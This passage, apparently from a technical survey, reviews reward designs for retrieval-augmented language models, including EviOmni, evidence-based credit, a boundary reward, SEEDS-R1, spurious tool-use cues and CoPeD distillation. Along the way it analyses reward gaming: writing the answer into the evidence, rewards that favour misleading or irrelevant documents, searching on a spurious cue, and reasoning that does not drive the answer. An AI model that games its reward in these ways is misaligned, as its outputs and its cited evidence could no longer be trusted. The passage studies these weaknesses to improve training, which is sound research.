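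### Rewards that depend on the correct answer

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system called EviOmni. It reads five retrieved passages, writes out its reasoning, and then writes a short piece of evidence. During training it answers the question three times: from the passages and its reasoning, from the evidence alone, and from everything together. The reward is:

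reward = 0.8 × answer score + 0.1 × length score + 0.1 × format score

The answer score is the average F1 of the three answers. The length score is higher when the evidence is short compared with the passages, with a maximum at a tenth of their length, and when the reasoning is long compared with the evidence. The format score is 1 if the response has the required layout.

When EviOmni answers from the evidence alone, it acts as the predictor in a rationale model. If S3 leads it to answer yes, S3 earns the same answer score as S1 and S2 together. Both selections also get the full score for short evidence, because they are short relative to the five 100-word passages. S3 then gets a slightly higher reasoning score because it is shorter. The model could also write the answer into the evidence, since it generates this text freely and no part of the reward depends on whether the text comes from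 the passages.

Using a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5, EviOmni compressed the passages 38-fold on Natural Questions, to about 13 words of evidence, and 33-fold on HotpotQA, to about 15. A separate model answered 41.1 per cent of Natural Questions exactly right from this evidence, compared with 42.0 per cent from the full passages. On HotpotQA, it did slightly better with the evidence than with the passages, at 20.5 against 19.2 per cent. This compression is useful, but 15 words can rarely state both facts behind a two-step question, so a reader often couldn't check the answer from them.

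Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, work with a model that can run up to three searches before answering. With a reward for the final answer alone, every search in a successful attempt gets equal credit, including useless ones. If all the attempts fail, no search gets any credit. Wang and colleagues therefore score the retrieved documents D by how likely they make the correct answer a, which has L tokens:

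Φ(D) = (1/L) Σₜ log p(aₜ | question, D, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

A frozen copy of the current model computes this score from the question and the documents only. It doesn't see the reasoning or the search queries, so the model can't raise the score by hinting at an answer in its own text. In the better of their two versions, the credit for search k is:

credit = [Φ(documents after the last search) − Φ(documents before search k)] / 6

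Training compares this credit with the credit from other attempts at the same question, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of that result to the advantage of the tokens that produced the search. A search that returns nothing new can't earn positive credit.

Counting the later gains lets training reward a first search that finds only a linking fact. For example, one test question asks where the country with the ISO code CV is located. A model trained on final answers repeated its first search twice and answered "Cabo Verde". The model trained with the extra credit found the same name, searched for its location, and answered "central Atlantic Ocean".

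Across seven datasets, the extra credit raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 37.2 to 38.2 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 37.8 to 42.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's gain is smaller when measured against the best competing method that Wang and colleagues trained, which reached 41.1 per cent. More frequent feedback alone did not improve accuracy. A variant that credited only the search query, without the reasoning before it, also gave a signal in 98 per cent of the cases where every attempt had failed, but the smaller model scored 35.3 per cent with it, lower than when trained on answers alone.

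Φ is the answer term log p(y | z, q) from the derivation of the answer-only objective, averaged over the answer's tokens. Hiding the model's reasoning from the scorer removes one way of inflating the score, but a document still scores well if it makes the correct answer likely for any reason, such as containing a word like "officially".

### Rewarding documents that are hard to answer from

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, deliberately avoid documents that make the answer too easy. They argue that passages stating the answer outright encourage shortcuts, and that a model learns most from evidence it can use only some of the time. Their selector chooses five of 25 retrieved documents. A second model, the generator, answers ten times from each choice, and p is the share of answers that are right. The selector's main reward is:

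boundary reward = min(p / 0.5, (1 − p) / 0.5)

This term is highest when the generator is right half the time and zero when the generator is always right or always wrong. The total adds 0.2 times the documents' average relevance score, subtracts a penalty for choosing the wrong number of documents, and is zero if the output is malformed.

Sun and colleagues train the selector, freeze it, train the generator on the evidence it selects, and repeat this cycle up to three times. They then discard the selector, and the finished generator answers from ordinary search results. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method averaged 39.1 per cent exactly correct answers across seven datasets, compared with 31.8 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on retrieved passages.

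It is less clear how much of this comes from the selector. On three of the datasets, the full method averaged 44.2 per cent, and a version without selector training averaged 42.2. On HotpotQA, the version without selector training did better, at 41.9 per cent against 38.8. This is surprising for a method meant to encourage reasoning across documents.

A success rate of one half can also have causes other than useful difficulty. If a question has two possible answers and the documents are irrelevant, the generator may guess and earn close to the full boundary reward. The method is safer for open-ended questions, where a guess is rarely right.

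Ambiguous questions cause a related problem. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is which retired Argentine forward was a main player for Valencia, and the expected answer is Claudio López. By the third cycle, the selector has surrounded the two useful documents with others, including one about Mario Kempes. Sun and colleagues call this document misleading, but it describes Kempes as a retired Argentine forward and one of Valencia's most iconic players, so he fits the question too. The selector would receive the maximum reward if the generator divided its answers equally between the two men.

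### Rewarding labelled documents

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEEDS*, let a search agent see a short preview of each retrieved document before it chooses which to open. For a Wikipedia passage, the preview is the title and a stretch of text that shares words with the search query. Most of their results come from prompting an existing model, with no training. In a trained version, SEEDS-R1, the agent earns 1 for an exactly correct answer plus a selection reward:

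selection reward = 0.15 × (evidence documents opened) − 0.05 × (other documents opened) − 0.15 × (evidence documents previewed but never opened)

The last penalty applies only if the final answer is wrong, and the total stays between −0.6 and 0.6. Opening the same evidence document twice earns nothing extra.

The reward measures different things in the two datasets because their labels differ. For HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues reward the articles that annotators marked as supporting the answer, so a document that supplies only the linking fact still counts. They treat unmarked documents that contain the answer as neutral. For Natural Questions, they reward any document that contains the answer's words, so a document can earn the reward by mentioning the right name in an unrelated context.

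Liu and colleagues report that SEEDS-R1's average share of exactly correct answers rose from 37.1 to 39.3 per cent, with mixed results across datasets. Reinforcement learning changed evidence selection more than accuracy. The share of previewed evidence documents that the agent opened rose from 42 to 88 per cent on HotpotQA and from 32 to 74 per cent on Natural Questions. These selection figures are averages over training questions, not separate test data.

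The ferry example shows how differently the four rewards score the same evidence. The table uses the invented probabilities of "yes" from earlier: 0.90 from S3, 0.88 from S1 and S2, and 0.62 from an unrelated sentence, the same as from the question alone. It treats each sentence as a separate document and omits the smaller terms.

| Reward | S3 | S1 and S2 | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
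| EviOmni, average score for the answer from evidence alone | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Evidence-based credit, gain in log-likelihood | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Boundary reward | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| SEEDS-R1, with S1 and S2 labelled | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The first two rewards repeat the weakness of the answer-only objective. The boundary reward scores the real evidence slightly above S3, but it scores an unrelated sentence far above both. Only the labels clearly favour S1 and S2. In practice, SEEDS labels whole documents, so it would reward opening the ferry passage without distinguishing between its sentences. Labels based on the answer's words would also be useless here, because no sentence contains "yes".

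### Tests with misleading documents

Zhao and colleagues added up to eight random irrelevant passages to the five that EviOmni normally reads. With all eight added, EviOmni still scored higher than an earlier evidence filter did with none. Random passages are an easy test, though, and Chen and colleagues' older extractors also lost only a point or two with irrelevant text inserted.

A harder test used two multi-hop datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, where each question typically has two relevant paragraphs and eight or nine distractors. "Reasoning first" is a baseline that uses chain-of-thought prompting to extract relevant information before answering.

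| Dataset | All paragraphs | Reasoning first | EviOmni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.4 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| MuSiQue | 11.8 | 16.0 | 18.0 |

EviOmni has the highest exact-match score on both datasets, without having trained on either. But the baseline achieves about 70 per cent of EviOmni's gain over reading all the paragraphs, so most of the improvement probably comes from reasoning before extracting, not from EviOmni's reward. The scores measure only whether the answers were correct, not whether the evidence contained the necessary facts.

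Liu and colleagues tested the untrained version of SEEDS by replacing some of the retrieved documents with others on the same topic, while keeping every document that contained the answer. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on six datasets with QwQ-32B, a language model trained for reasoning. The other two agents read a fixed number of top-ranked documents after each search.

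| Share of other documents replaced | SEEDS | Top 3 documents | Top 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 42.1 | 38.2 | 36.0 |
| 50% | 42.3 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| 80% | 42.9 | 36.8 | 36.9 |

SEEDS opened only 6 to 8 per cent of the inserted documents. But both SEEDS and the agent that read ten documents did better with 80 per cent of the documents replaced than with none replaced. The replacements came from further down the search ranking, so they were probably less confusing than the originals. The test shows that SEEDS can ignore weakly related text, but we can learn little from it about how SEEDS would handle documents written to resemble the evidence, such as Jia and Liang's distractors.

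The preview adds a risk because it shows the part of the document that best matches the search query. A document containing S4 would have a preview that looks highly relevant to the ferry question. A good test for SEEDS would insert documents in which one passage repeats the question and the rest does not support the answer.

Wang and colleagues' experiments don't include deliberately misleading documents. Sun and colleagues varied the number of documents from one to 30, and their generator beat an ordinary one throughout that range. Their experiment tests how well a generator tolerates ordinary search results more than how well it resists a particular cue.

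### When the model already knows the answer

A large language model can often answer from what it learned in earlier training, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it used the retrieved documents. This is a more serious version of the problem of answering from the question alone. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, QwQ-32B gave exactly correct answers to 35.4 per cent of questions with no documents and 33.7 per cent with ten retrieved documents. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 66.4 per cent without documents and 69.6 per cent with SEEDS.

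When a model already remembers the answer, the rewards are affected in different ways. EviOmni can earn its full answer score with irrelevant evidence, which leaves mainly the length score to distinguish one piece of evidence from another. Wang and colleagues' credit is less affected, because it measures only how much the documents improve the answer's likelihood. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.95, documents can raise the log-likelihood by at most about 0.05. When training the selector, Sun and colleagues drop questions that their generator almost always or almost never gets right. The labels in SEEDS-R1 reward the same documents regardless of what the model remembers.

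### A cue that triggers a search

A shortcut can also determine whether a model looks for evidence at all. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can search the web and run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from code. The researchers added a cue to all the factual questions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems. The table gives the search rate on these problems without and with the cue.

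| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web index entry | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

Adding the same text changed the search rate by less than 2 points in agents trained without the cues. Measuring accuracy would not reliably have revealed the problem. With the web index label, the agent made many needless searches on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent. With the answer tags, accuracy fell from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent.

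The agent did not learn the corresponding cue for code. When Yang and colleagues added cues such as a Python notebook header to the mathematics problems in training, these cues changed the rate of Python calls on factual questions by between −0.3 and 5.2 points, about the same as in agents trained without them. They attribute this to the agent's failure to learn the mathematics task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, but its accuracy on DeepMath stayed at about 45 to 50 per cent. Without a reliable habit of using Python successfully, the agent had little to associate with the cue.

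The cue's meaning also mattered. Code-related cues on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The strength of the correlation mattered too. For the answer-tag cue, the increase on DeepMath was 21.7 points when the cue always appeared with factual questions, 11.7 points when it did so 80 per cent of the time, and zero at 70 per cent.

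These results come from one training run per condition, and the explanation based on competence rests on only two tasks, which differ in many other ways. Seventy per cent may not be a safe level for every cue, but the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can teach an agent to search for the wrong reason.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then changed the search rate by 0.3 points or less. These figures are for mathematics problems, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would score equally well. A full test would also check that the agent still searches when it needs to, and could include the opposite cue, which makes the agent skip a search and answer from memory.

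### Learning to correct wrong reasoning

Small models can learn shortcuts from larger ones through distillation, which trains them on reasoning and answers that the larger models wrote. If the reasoning adds no information to the question or doesn't support the answer, the small model may learn to predict the answer directly from the question and produce reasoning that has no effect on that answer.

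Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, try to prevent this with a method called CoPeD. They prompt GPT-3.5 to write both correct and faulty reasoning for each training question. They count reasoning as correct if it ends in the right answer, although such reasoning can still contain mistakes. The small model then has two tasks with equal weight:

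1. Given the question, write the correct reasoning, state that it is right, and give the answer.
2. Given the question and the faulty reasoning, marked as wrong, write the correct reasoning.

The second task never asks for an answer, so the model can't do it by linking the question with one.

CoPeD also gives some examples more weight than others. If Lᵣ is the loss on the reasoning and Lₐ the loss on the answer, the weight falls as this sum rises:

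Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|

The sum is always twice the larger of the two losses, although Xie and colleagues describe its last term as a measure of how well the reasoning and the answer agree. An example therefore gets a high weight whenever the model finds both the reasoning and the answer easy to predict, even if it can guess the answer from the question. The weighting can filter out noisy examples, but it can't identify those in which the answer depends on the reasoning.

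With this method, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model correctly answered 69.8 per cent of held-out questions from the tasks it trained on, compared with 58.5 per cent for ordinary distillation. Across five test sets it averaged 52.9 per cent, while the strongest competing method averaged 49.9. With the newer Mistral-7B, the competing method was slightly ahead, at 61.6 per cent against 61.2. GPT-4 judged that the reasoning supported the model's own answer in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 67.9 per cent for ordinary distillation.

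That last measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a model can write convincing reasoning and still get its answer from the question. A more direct test would be to change the reasoning before the model answers and check whether the answer changes.

CoPeD trains a model to write reasoning rather than select text, but its second task could also be used to train an extractor. Given the ferry question and S3, labelled as a wrong selection, the extractor would have to return S1 and S2. The developer would need marked evidence to know which selections are wrong.

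### Question likelihood in retrieval

None of the four rewards above measures how likely the evidence makes the question. That measure is used mainly in retrieval, where a system has to find relevant passages before anyone knows the answer. One example is the retriever that learns by reconstructing questions. *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation* (Sachan et al., 2022) proposed another method, in which a search fetches candidate passages and a pretrained language model ranks them by how likely each makes the question. The ranking needs no answers, relevance labels or further training. Sun and colleagues list it among several ways of ranking documents with a language model, alongside asking the model to judge relevance, compare two documents or order a whole list.

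A retriever doesn't need to be as precise as an extractor, because it returns many passages for a later model to read. A passage that merely repeats the question takes up only one place in the retriever's list, but if an extractor selects only that passage, the reader has no real evidence.

A developer could add question likelihood to Wang and colleagues' credit without changing much else. Their frozen scorer already computes the probability of the answer given the question and the documents, and in one more pass it could compute the probability of the question given the documents alone. With the earlier figures and a weight of 0.1, S1 and S2 would move ahead of S3, but S4 would still score highest.

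### Selected evidence and citations

A system can show a reader text from at least three stages of its work. EviOmni writes its evidence first, and the model that answers receives only the question and that evidence. In Sun and colleagues' system, the generator receives all the retrieved documents and cites some of them in its reasoning before it answers. Other systems, such as FiD-Ex, add citations after the answer, so the answer need not depend on them.

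SEEDS is harder to classify. The agent chooses documents before it answers, but it has already read previews of all the candidates, and the training reward lets it answer from a preview without opening the document. A list of opened documents may leave out the text the answer came from, so a developer should log the previews as well.

Sun and colleagues tested whether their generator depended on the documents it cited. They recorded its citations, then asked the same questions again, once without the cited documents and once with only those documents. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. The last column gives the score of the Qwen model before their training, with no documents.

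| Dataset | All documents | Cited documents removed | Only cited documents | Original model, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.9 | 20.4 | 47.3 | 13.4 |
| HotpotQA | 38.8 | 12.2 | 38.5 | 18.3 |
| Bamboogle | 39.6 | 15.3 | 40.1 | 12.0 |

Removing the cited documents lowered the generator's score by 24 to 27 points, leaving it close to what the original model scored from memory. Removing all the other documents made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the generator's correct answers usually depended on the documents it cited, although the totals don't show how often any individual citation mattered.

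Like ERASER's deletion measure, the test can't detect a misleading document that the generator both relied on and cited. The citation reward doesn't solve this problem, because it does not depend on what the cited documents contain. It gives full marks for citing exactly two documents and half marks for citing one or three. Checking whether a citation supports the answer still requires reading the cited document or running an entailment check like the one Eisenstein and colleagues used.
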